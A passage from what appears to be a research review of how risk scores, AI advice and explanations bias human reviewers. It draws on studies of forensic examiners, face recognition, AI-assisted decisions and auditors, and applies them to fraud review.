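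Experiments avoid this problem by choosing the suspect at random. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment by Charman and colleagues in which people compared photographs of four suspects with a computer-generated likeness of the perpetrator. The researchers picked one suspect at random and told participants that two eyewitnesses had implicated him. Participants judged that suspect to look most like the perpetrator. *A Biased Opinion* cites a similar result with fingerprints, which people were more likely to call a match if the suspect fitted the stereotype of someone who commits that type of crime.

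It is reasonable to become more suspicious of a man after two witnesses have named him. But their accusation does not change his photograph, so it is a mistake to see a stronger resemblance in his face because of it. Someone who then treats the resemblance as further evidence counts the accusation twice. A fraud reviewer would make the same mistake by finding a signature less convincing because the account is new.

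Professional experience may offer little protection against bias. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment by van den Eeden and colleagues in which biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally. The information changed both what the two groups thought of a mock crime scene and what they did there, so it could have changed which evidence they found.

### Fingerprint examiners and case information

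Comparing fingerprints can require judgment because the marks people leave at crime scenes are often smudged or incomplete. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five experts pairs of prints they had matched in old cases, along with new, potentially biasing information. The experts had agreed to be tested but did not know when. Most changed their conclusions, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

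Five people are too few to show how common such reversals are. In a second study, which Stewart and Kukucka summarise, Dror and Charlton told examiners that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements, and the information had more effect on difficult prints than on easy ones. By analogy, flagged factors should do the most harm in ambiguous files, where reviewers most need help.

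Context can affect whether a fingerprint examiner thinks there is enough evidence to decide. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim had examiners judge whether crime-scene prints were good enough to compare. Examiners were more inclined to say yes when a non-matching print from a known person was shown beside the crime-scene print, even if the crime-scene print was highly unsuitable. A reviewer given a list of flagged factors might similarly feel ready to decide a case with too little evidence, when they should ask the applicant for another document.

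### Candidate lists in an altered order

*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) is the closest precedent for fraud review. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) searches a database for prints similar to one from a crime scene and lists the candidates from most to least similar, each with a score. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. As in fraud review, an algorithm selects what a person looks at and the person makes the decision.

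Dror and Wertheim put altered lists into the ordinary work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study. In the first experiment, each examiner received 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. The researchers placed the true match at the top of the list, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom, or left it out. Most lists contained no match, as in real casework. The examiners had to compare every candidate, so each made 2,400 comparisons. Two further experiments used new prints and also altered the scores.

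| What the researchers altered | True matches missed | False identifications | Overall effect on missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the true match | 502 of 1,832 | 49 | None |
| Order and scores | 304 of 1,224 | 31 | More misses in reordered lists, no effect of scores |
| Position, order and scores | 285 of 1,832 | 22 | None |

In the first experiment, examiners missed 26.2% of matches at the top of the list and 26.3% of those at the bottom, but they spent more time on the matching print when it came first. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match that was lower down. The examiners chose their own speed, so this does not prove that haste caused the errors.

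False identifications clustered in the first two positions of the list, but there were only 49 in more than 53,000 comparisons with non-matching prints. Dror and Wertheim classed 37 as possible clerical errors because the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top.

Examiners may have wrongly chosen candidates near the top because those prints looked more like the crime-scene print, rather than because of their position. Dror and Wertheim tried to rule this out by looking only at lists that contained the true match, where examiners had still wrongly chosen prints near the top. Without the possible clerical errors, no such mistakes remained in the 20-candidate lists, and the effect of position in the 10-candidate lists was not statistically significant. The evidence that a high rank makes examiners accept the wrong print therefore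 rests on very few errors.

In the second experiment, putting the candidates in a random order raised the odds of missing the true match by about 47%, while spreading the scores further apart had no overall effect. Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank influences examiners more than scores do. But reordering also changed the scores shown beside the prints, and the average score beside a true match fell from 2,936 to 1,539. The examiners may have missed more matches because of the low score, the low rank or both. In the third experiment, none of the three factors (reordering, the scores and the position of the match) had an overall effect on misses.

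Later summaries can overstate these findings. Stewart and Kukucka cite the journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), for the claim that examiners more often identified whichever print was at the top, whether or not it matched. The original report has stronger evidence for an effect on attention than for one on decisions.

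An effect on attention would still matter in fraud work. An agency may sort its queue by risk score, and reviewers might then spend less time on the cases at the bottom. A screen may also sort the flagged factors by their contribution to the score, and a reviewer might then check the new bank account thoroughly and the address mismatch only briefly. In the benefit example, the mismatch would be more useful to check, because a call to the landlord could clear it up, while confirming that the account is new would reveal nothing more.

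Dror and Wertheim do not conclude that agencies should shuffle the lists. An AFIS usually puts the true match at the top when it finds one, so the ranking can save examiners time and may improve their accuracy. The experimenters deliberately made the ranking uninformative, so following it could not help.

### Faces with scores and biographies

Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of a number and a verbal description in the same study. They asked 149 members of the public to compare photographs of real crime suspects with three candidates that a face-recognition system had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the suspect. In one task, the candidates carried confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers assigned at random. In the other, one candidate, chosen at random, was described as having convictions for similar crimes, another as having been in prison when the crime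 took place, and the third as having served in the military.

| Information shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

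The scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people identified. The biographies affected similarity ratings less but strongly affected identification. If fraud review followed this pattern, the flagged factors would be more dangerous than the risk score, because they would change reviewers' decisions while the score would change only their ratings.

However, the study cannot establish that. The task with scores used only White faces, and the task with biographies used only Black faces. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. All three scores were also high, so participants had little reason to reject the candidate with an 84. A criminal record is also far more incriminating than a late-night application, because it describes a person's past conduct.

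Participants also chose a man who was in prison at the time of the robbery, and so could not have committed it, about as often as the man with military service. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the timing. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. A reviewer who skims a list of factors could likewise read a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for suspicion.

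A bare flag may bias reviewers more than a score does. Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed people real output from a highly accurate system, either as a similarity score or only as a "match" or "non-match" decision. Both groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the decision leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The system made no errors on these faces, so the experiment could not show whether a score helps people notice when the system is wrong.

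Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested people with a face-recognition system that made errors. In one condition, the system was wrong only on the pairs of faces that people found easiest, yet participants still often failed to correct it. They also overruled many of its correct decisions. People who can judge a case well alone may not do so after seeing an answer.

Police can also assume that a wrong candidate is the culprit and build a case against that person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved mistaken face recognition. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a system matched him to the suspect in an assault.

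### What carries over to fraud review

In the dice experiment, any influence of the number on the sentence is an error because the number is random. A risk score carries some information, so only influence beyond what that information justifies counts as anchoring. Experiments with random numbers show that such excess influence can occur, but not how large it is when the number deserves some weight.

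Anchoring on a risk score could even protect honest applicants. A reviewer who knows only that the system flagged a request might assume that fraud is more likely than not, and seeing a score of 20% would lower that estimate. Mueller and colleagues found that showing people only a decision pushed them towards agreeing with it, which fits this possibility, although the task was matching faces. Hiding the score to prevent anchoring, while still showing the flag and the factors, may lead reviewers to overestimate the risk.

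Dror and Wertheim point out that bias changes a decision only when it moves the person's judgement past the threshold for acting. A reviewer who declines requests only when their estimate is above 67% will still approve an applicant if anchoring raises the estimate from 5% to 12%. The same seven-point increase matters when the estimate is near the threshold, or if the agency records the estimate and uses it later.

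Forensic scientists have another reason to keep case information from examiners, and it applies only partly to fraud review. A court treats a fingerprint match as separate from the other evidence. Stewart and Kukucka argue that an identification based on a suspect's record has no value even when it is correct, because it does not come from the examiner's expertise. A court that assumes it does may give the identification too much weight and count the record twice. Stewart and Kukucka favour hiding scores from examiners, or delaying them until the examiner has recorded a judgement, an approach related to sequential unmasking. A fraud reviewer, by contrast, usually has to reach the best decision from everything the agency knows, including the score. The forensic argument applies when the agency also treats that decision as an independent check on the model, as DWP does when it counts a declined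 payment as a correct referral.

The time available also matters. An analyst who approves or declines a payment within minutes, from a fixed screen, has few chances to collect one-sided evidence, so the main risk is a biased reading of the evidence on the screen. A caseworker who can telephone a bank or a landlord also chooses what to find out, and a fraud unit that works on a case for weeks can make that choice many times. Findley and Scott's account of tunnel vision therefore fits the fraud unit much better than the payments analyst. Short reviews are not necessarily safer, since examiners in the first fingerprint experiment were more likely to miss lower-ranked matches when they worked quickly. But Röseler and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that a shorter deadline would by itself increase anchoring on a score.

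Detectives also differ from fraud reviewers in what they need to explain. They usually know that a crime has taken place, so when evidence clears one suspect, they look for another. Most flagged benefit requests involve no fraud, and a reviewer who doubts a flag has to look for an ordinary explanation, such as a recent house move.

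## Experiments on AI scores and explanations

Experiments in which people make decisions with an AI's help are closer to fraud review than the experiments with dice, because the advice comes from a model and usually deserves some weight. Most take place online and use tasks that amateurs can attempt, such as predicting exam results or car prices. The most useful ones show some people the AI's answer alone and others the answer with reasons, which separates the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answer.

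### Moving a score up or down

COMPAS is a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In one online experiment, 225 people read short descriptions of 40 real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the descriptions and was right 54.2% of the time. A second group also saw the COMPAS scores and was right 51.0% of the time. A third saw the scores with a warning that some studies had questioned their fairness to minorities, and was right 53.5% of the time. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. COMPAS itself was right 65.0% of the time, so people who saw the scores could have improved their accuracy by more than ten percentage points by copying them.

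A follow-up experiment lowered each defendant's score by three points for one group of participants and raised it by three for another, within the limits of a scale from 0 to 10. Participants then gave their own risk ratings, which averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The two versions of a score were never more than six points apart, so participants' ratings moved, on average, at least a third as much as the scores did. The researchers, using their own measure, put the figure at 57%.

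The scores shifted people's ratings a lot in the second experiment but did not make their predictions more accurate in the first. People may have followed the scores in the wrong cases. Scale distortion, where people use the scale differently without changing what they believe, could also explain part of the result, since the second experiment measured ratings rather than yes-or-no predictions.

It is also unclear whether the scores influenced people too much. Participants believed that the scores came from a real risk-assessment program, and the unaltered program was better at the task than they were. It is sensible to give a better forecaster's estimate at least half the weight. The experiment does show that people pass on much of the error in a faulty score, which is bad for the defendant even if the participants had good reason to trust the score.

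The warning about fairness probably made little difference because it did not tell people which scores to doubt. A note on a fraud screen that "the model can make mistakes" would have the same weakness.

### Is it anchoring to follow good advice?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, define anchoring on an AI's output with a modified version of Bayes' rule:

final odds = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

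An ideal reasoner has exponents of 1. A reviewer who anchors on the AI's output has a β greater than 1 and gives that output too much weight. A reviewer with confirmation bias has a γ greater than 1 and gives too much weight to their prior belief. In the benefit example, a score of 20% multiplies the odds implied by the 2% base rate by about 12. A reviewer with a β of 1.3 would multiply them by about 26 and arrive at a probability of 35%. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.25.

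In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues had 47 online workers predict whether students would pass a course, using facts such as past failures and absences along with an AI's prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction to see whether participants would notice. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

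Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time reduces anchoring. The estimated gain was about one percentage point per second, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8, so the true effect could be very small. Collins also points out that the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and that we can't tell from disagreement with the AI how people reached their answers. They may have adjusted away from an anchor, or deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to.

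Extra time helped with only some errors. The AI also made seven mistakes of its own in the 28 cases that the researchers did not alter. Participants disagreed with it in only about 10% of those 28 cases, however long they had. Even if all these disagreements were justified, they would have caught only about 40% of the seven mistakes. More time seems to have helped only where participants already knew enough to see that the AI was wrong. Similarly, an extra ten minutes would do little to help a fraud reviewer if nothing in the file could clear the applicant.

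The second experiment had 479 participants and a weaker AI, which the researchers trained without three important facts that participants could see, such as weekly study hours. The AI was right 60% of the time, compared with 61.9% for people working alone. Groups with the AI's advice scored between 61.0% and 61.9%.

Although these averages are similar, the effect of the AI's advice varied widely between cases. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, while three groups that saw its advice were right only 36% to 38% of the time. A fourth group also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and had more time when it was low. This group was right 43.8% of the time in the same cases. When the AI was right, its advice improved people's accuracy, which made up for the losses.

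Rastogi and colleagues attribute the losses to anchoring. Collins objects that people could have avoided the losses only by ignoring the AI completely, although the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and had chosen practice cases to match that figure. Collins adds that the groups that followed wrong advice less often also followed correct advice less often.

Rastogi and colleagues' formula supports this objection. People who work alone give the AI no weight (β = 0). People who give it the correct weight (β = 1) will still follow some wrong advice, and in those cases they will do worse than someone working alone. Anchoring, as Rastogi and colleagues define it, means giving the AI more than the correct weight (β > 1), and a comparison with people working alone cannot detect that.

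Participants may even have given the advice too little weight, given what they believed about it. If a person who is right 62% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in about 78% of the disagreements. Someone who believed the 85% figure should usually have deferred to the AI, and would then have been wrong in most of the cases where the AI was wrong. Participants who had the AI's advice were right in more than a third of the cases where the AI was wrong with low confidence. This calculation is only a rough guide, because some of those cases may have been clear enough to justify overruling the AI.

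Collins argues that people usually rely on AI too little, and cites an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants could adjust a statistical model's forecasts. In one group the adjustments made no difference, and in another they increased the error. This argument depends on the AI being better than the person, and in fraud review it applies differently to the score and the flag. The same reviewer could rely on the model too little by ignoring a well-calibrated score of 20%, and far too much by treating the flag as a recommendation to decline, because four out of five flags with that score are wrong.

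Collins is right that the experiment does not establish a bias. The false accuracy figure is enough to explain much of the harm. A fraud agency could cause similar harm by telling reviewers that its model is "85% accurate", because a model can be right about 85% of all applications while most of its flags are wrong.

### First impressions of a model

If the order of information alone changes how much people trust an AI, that information cannot fully justify their trust. Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested for this effect in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, with 110 students using a search tool for cooking videos. The students checked whether kitchen staff followed eight rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The AI recognised the objects and actions in four of the rules well, but often missed those in the other four.

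Students who started with the AI's strengths made more errors than those who started with its weaknesses. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. Half of the students also saw explanations, which showed the video segments the AI had used and what it had detected in them. These students needed fewer searches for each rule but made no fewer errors, and the explanations did not reduce the effect of order.

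The difference in errors is not clear evidence of bias, because a student who has seen only successes has good reason to trust the tool at that point and will be unprepared for its first failure. The questions at the end give better evidence, because by then both groups had worked through the same eight rules. Students who had started with the AI's weaknesses still underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. However, students had chosen their own searches, so the two groups had not seen exactly the same results.

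The explanations also gave students a false sense of understanding. Nourani and colleagues asked them to predict the AI's output for new images. Students with explanations were right 59.9% of the time and those without 60.1%, but the students with explanations were more confident in their predictions.

A new fraud reviewer is more likely to see the model's failures first. If 20% of flags are correct, about a third of new reviewers will have false alarms in all of their first five cases. If they react like the students, they may underestimate the model for some time. A reviewer whose first two cases are fraudulent may overestimate it. This assumes that reviewers learn whether their cases were fraudulent, which may take months or never happen.

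### What an explanation adds to the answer

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues compared people working alone, people who saw an AI's prediction, and people who saw the prediction with an explanation. Each of the 300 online workers judged 50 cases. Half the workers predicted whether a person had a high income, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, and half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, where it was right about 69% of the time. Each explanation was a short rule listing features that were enough to determine the AI's prediction. The rules came from a method called anchor LIME, whose name has nothing to do with anchoring bias.

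The AI's prediction made people more accurate about income, and adding an explanation brought no significant further gain. Neither significantly changed their accuracy about reoffending. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could partly tell when to trust it, but the explanation did not improve this ability. In the reoffending task, ten of the 50 people who saw only the prediction did better than the AI, compared with three of the 50 who also saw explanations. With such small numbers, this difference could be due to chance.

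People who saw explanations judged income clearly more accurately than people working alone, but most of the gain came from the AI's prediction. Without a group that saw only the prediction, researchers could have credited that gain to the explanations.

Specialists showed a similar pattern in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant.

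An experiment can also compare people's answers with their own earlier answers. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a written argument or a heatmap of the image. The researchers told the students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

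Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. After the explanation, accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

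The staged design may also underestimate the effect of explanations, because the students had already answered twice before they saw one. A second experiment with 100 students avoided this by showing everything at once to separate groups of 20. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another. When the AI was wrong, students who read written explanations found the right answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. The differences across the groups on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

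In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested SHAP explanations, a kind that fraud systems often show but neither earlier experiment used. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP contributions for features of the car. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

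On average, people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about 1.0 times in twelve, and corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help 0.6 times. The reported correlations imply that people with SHAP explanations made about 0.29 more harmful changes each and 0.08 more helpful ones, a net loss of about 0.2 correct answers in twelve. With 200 participants, neither difference is statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that SHAP explanations made decisions worse.

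Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a model of how the explanations might work. People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with those beliefs made more harmful changes. Among people who held these two beliefs equally strongly, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes. In the model's standardised units, the harmful effects through the two beliefs add up to 0.428 and the separate beneficial effect is −0.255, which leaves a total of 0.173 in the harmful direction.

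Only the first step in this chain comes from random assignment. Participants answered the questions about transparency, competence and responsibility after the twelve cars, so those who had often followed the AI may have called it competent for that reason. The first step is also weak. Multiplying its coefficient of 0.192 by 0.173 gives an effect of about 0.03 on harmful changes, which is close to zero.

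In the same model, the total effect of perceived transparency on helpful changes was 0.174, nearly equal to its effect on harmful ones. People who felt they understood the AI apparently followed it more often whether it was right or wrong. The two effects roughly cancel when the AI is right half the time, but in a fraud queue where 20% of flags are right, this tendency would reduce accuracy.

### Explanations that make errors easy to see

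Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answer much easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the AI's answer.

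Across five studies, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake without solving the maze.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, improved accuracy. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right, up") did not help, because following it took too much effort. When the researchers coloured the part of the route after the illegal crossing blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people rarely follow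 an AI once they can see that it is wrong.

A larger bonus also reduced over-reliance in the fourth study, in which 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. Highlighting the route, which made errors easier to find, had a larger estimated effect than the bonus (2.47 versus 0.93 on the statistical model's scale).

A different kind of explanation helped in another experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty students, divided into groups of 20, answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also read its written argument scored 72.5%. Those who read the argument agreed more often with the AI's correct answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and found the right answer more often when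 the AI was wrong (47.5% versus 27.5%).

A display with these effects would help even in a queue of mostly false alarms. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the two improvements add up to the observed gain of 24 percentage points. If the AI were right only 20% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the gain would still be about 21 points. But the students still missed more than half of the AI's errors, and fraud case files don't work like logic questions.

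Detecting fake hotel reviews is closer to fraud work. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge 24 reviews, half of them fake. Participants answered alone, saw the verdict of an AI that was wrong half the time, and answered again. One group saw no explanation, another saw LIME highlights of the words that had influenced a classifier, and a third read a justification written by ChatGPT. The written justification slightly improved accuracy, even though ChatGPT could justify either verdict on the same review.

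Haduong and Smith also expected people to use the AI's advice better if they lost money for each mistake, but the penalty did not have that effect. With the penalty, people who saw no explanation or a written one were slightly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, though the effect of pressure on this measure was not statistically significant. A 30-second time limit reduced accuracy.

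This seems to contradict the maze study, where a larger reward did reduce over-reliance. The difference may be that people can solve a maze with effort, but they detect fake reviews only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Trying harder to avoid a penalty doesn't give them a way to find the answer. For the same reason, telling fraud reviewers to be more careful will achieve little if the file contains nothing they can use to check the flag.

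### Why the results conflict

The table compares the effects of adding an explanation to an AI's answer.

| Experiment | Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alufaisan and colleagues, income and reoffending | Short rule | No clear change in following it | No clear change in following it |
| Matschak and colleagues, car prices | SHAP contributions | 0.08 more helpful changes per person | 0.29 more harmful changes per person |
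| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, staged puzzles | Written argument or heatmap | Accuracy from 64.8% to 62.0% | Accuracy unchanged at 33.7% |
| Same work, logic questions | Written argument | Agreement from 62.5% to 89.2% | Right answers from 27.5% to 47.5% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes | Highlighted route | Higher accuracy overall | Less over-reliance |

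The explanations that helped most were ones people could check. A person can see whether a route through a maze crosses a wall, and can compare each step of a logical argument with the question. SHAP contributions do not allow this kind of check, because they can describe the model's reasoning perfectly even when its answer is wrong. For example, a person who knows that a car's mileage lowered the AI's estimate cannot judge from that whether the car is worth $15,000.

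The type of task matters too. Alufaisan and colleagues note that explanations helped in two earlier experiments where people judged hotel reviews and photographs of food. Explanations gave no benefit, or even did harm, in experiments on reoffending, loans, house prices and incomes. Participants in these experiments saw a few facts about a case and could not look up anything else, so they had no way to discover why the AI might be wrong. The puzzles and logic questions also differed in the AI model and in the quality of the explanations, so the logic explanations may have worked for reasons other than their written format.

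A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Collins cites, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 studies. Except in creative tasks, people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is a demanding standard, because a combination can fail it even when the AI helps the person. If a person alone is right 62% of the time, an AI alone 85% and the two together 75%, the AI has raised the person's accuracy by 13 percentage points, but the combination is still less accurate than the AI alone. An agency that has already decided to keep human reviewers mainly needs to know whether they do better with the score or the factors than without them.

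The reviewer may also be more accurate than the system. A system that declined all 1,000 flagged requests in the benefit example would be right 200 times, while the reviewers in the earlier invented table were right at least 800 times. Reviewers can do better because the file contains evidence that the model did not have. Most of the laboratory tasks do not give participants such extra evidence, so they may underestimate how useful a flagged factor can be to someone who can investigate it.

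Of the three flagged factors in the benefit example, the address mismatch is most like a route that crosses a wall, because the reviewer can call the landlord and may learn that it is wrong. The reviewer can only confirm the other two, and doing so might make them more certain that the applicant is guilty, even though they have no new evidence of fraud.

A reviewer's incentives may matter even when a check is easy. In the maze experiment, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance among participants who received a flat fee, so people do not always need a reward for being right. But at an agency that counts every declined request as a correct referral, a reviewer who declines an honest applicant may never learn of the mistake, while calling the landlord to check takes five minutes away from the next case.

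## Experiments with auditors, fraud analysts and public officials

Unlike most volunteers in online experiments, professionals know what an ordinary case looks like. The earliest fraud experiments with professionals involved auditors, who check companies' accounts and have long used lists of warning signs, or "red flags", such as heavy debts or a board that one family controls. The lists came from auditing standards rather than a model, so these experiments test the effect of listed reasons without a risk score.

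### Checklists of warning signs

In 1989, Pincus had some auditors assess the risk of fraud using a questionnaire about possible signs of it, while others assessed the risk unaided. Wood reports in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* that the questionnaire made no significant difference in a case without fraud, but that in a case with fraud, the auditors who used it gave lower risk ratings than those who didn't.

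Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found the same pattern with 69 auditors and a real fraud that the American financial regulator had pursued. Auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk lower than auditors without one. The experiment had no honest company for comparison, so it can't rule out that the checklist made auditors less suspicious of all companies. Pincus's experiment suggests it didn't, because ratings there fell significantly only for the fraudulent case.

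One possible reason that a list of warning signs makes people less suspicious is that most of the answers are "no". Wood's checklist has 19 yes-or-no questions, and even a fraudulent company will show only some of the signs, so the completed page can look reassuring. Pincus similarly suspected that unaided auditors concentrated on bad signs, while the questionnaire led others to consider a more balanced set. Flagged factors would not have this effect if the screen lists only features that raised the score, because the reviewer would not see any "no" answers.

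Wood proposed another reason, the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. A checklist describes a typical fraudulent company. Auditors who compare a client with that description may treat any feature that doesn't match as a sign of honesty, even if the feature has nothing to do with fraud.

To test this, Wood had 140 auditors with an average of about three years' experience read about a small textbook publisher. In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven seats on the board. In the low-risk version, managers earned fixed salaries and six of the directors came from outside the company. Half the files also contained six irrelevant facts, for example that the company had dropped one of its eleven holidays. About half the auditors completed the checklist as they read.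 They all then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9.

| File | Average rating with checklist | Average rating without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| High risk, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |

Irrelevant facts lowered checklist users' ratings by an average of 0.63 points, while the other auditors' ratings rose by 0.15. The difference between these changes was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04) but would not have been in a two-sided test.

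Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgement, but it may have helped auditors tell the high-risk company from the low-risk one. Checklist users rated the high-risk company 1.55 points higher, compared with 0.85 points higher among the other auditors. Wood did not test this difference, and a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations shows that it could be due to chance. Still, it is in the opposite direction to Pincus's result, so these experiments do not establish that checklists make auditors worse at distinguishing fraud from honest accounts.

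Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, defend checklists on other grounds. They point out that some of the criticism applies to generic lists whose items auditors combine by their own judgement. They recommend fitting the list to the client and combining the answers with a formal model. A statistical model by Bell and Carcello, described by Bourke and Van Peursem (2004) in *Detecting Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, provides some support for using a formal model. It weighted a handful of risk factors and assessed the risk of fraud more accurately than practising auditors.

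A modern fraud screen already follows both recommendations, because it flags factors specific to each case and combines them into a risk score by formula. The problem that Boritz and Timoshenko identify returns if the reviewer then adds up the factors again by intuition.

### Whether the lists narrowed the search

Pincus suspected that auditors who used the questionnaire had considered fewer relevant facts, but could not tell from their risk ratings. The auditors in Wood's study took 26 minutes with the checklist and 23 without it. They evidently did not stop reading early, although they may have spent the extra three minutes filling in the checklist.

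Asare and Wright come closer to measuring the search, because their auditors also planned which checks to carry out. The researchers compared these plans with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. Auditors who started from a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures, produced less effective plans for finding the fraud than auditors who started without one, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. This is evidence that a list can narrow an investigation, but the programme listed procedures and did not describe what was suspicious about the client.

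Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures than those who rated it lower, but they were more inclined to consult a specialist. Similarly, a risk score that makes a benefit reviewer more suspicious might not improve the checks, but still help if the reviewer passes the case to someone who knows more about stolen identities.

An assessment that auditors receive before they begin work resembles a risk score more closely than a checklist does. In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, auditors who started with a low assessment of fraud risk were less sceptical during the later work than auditors with no assessment. Those with a moderate or high assessment were more sceptical overall, but among senior auditors a high assessment made no difference. Some change in scepticism is justified if the early assessment is reliable. But a low assessment could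 still do harm, because the later work is auditors' chance to find what they missed during planning.

In 1997, Eining, Jones and Loebbecke compared a checklist, a statistical model and an expert system, which is a program that applies rules written to imitate a specialist. Their expert system combined the statistical model with a dialogue about the case, so it resembled a score with reasons, while the model alone resembled a bare score. Bourke and Van Peursem report that auditors with the expert system distinguished better between levels of fraud risk than auditors who saw only the model's suggested assessment. They also chose more consistent follow-up actions.

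This early result favours giving reasons, but a dialogue, unlike a list of three flagged factors, takes the auditor through the case step by step. Eining and colleagues also noted that most auditors had never knowingly encountered fraud by a company's managers. A fraud analyst who sees fraudulent payments every week probably has less to learn from a system's reasons.

### The first trial at an online merchant

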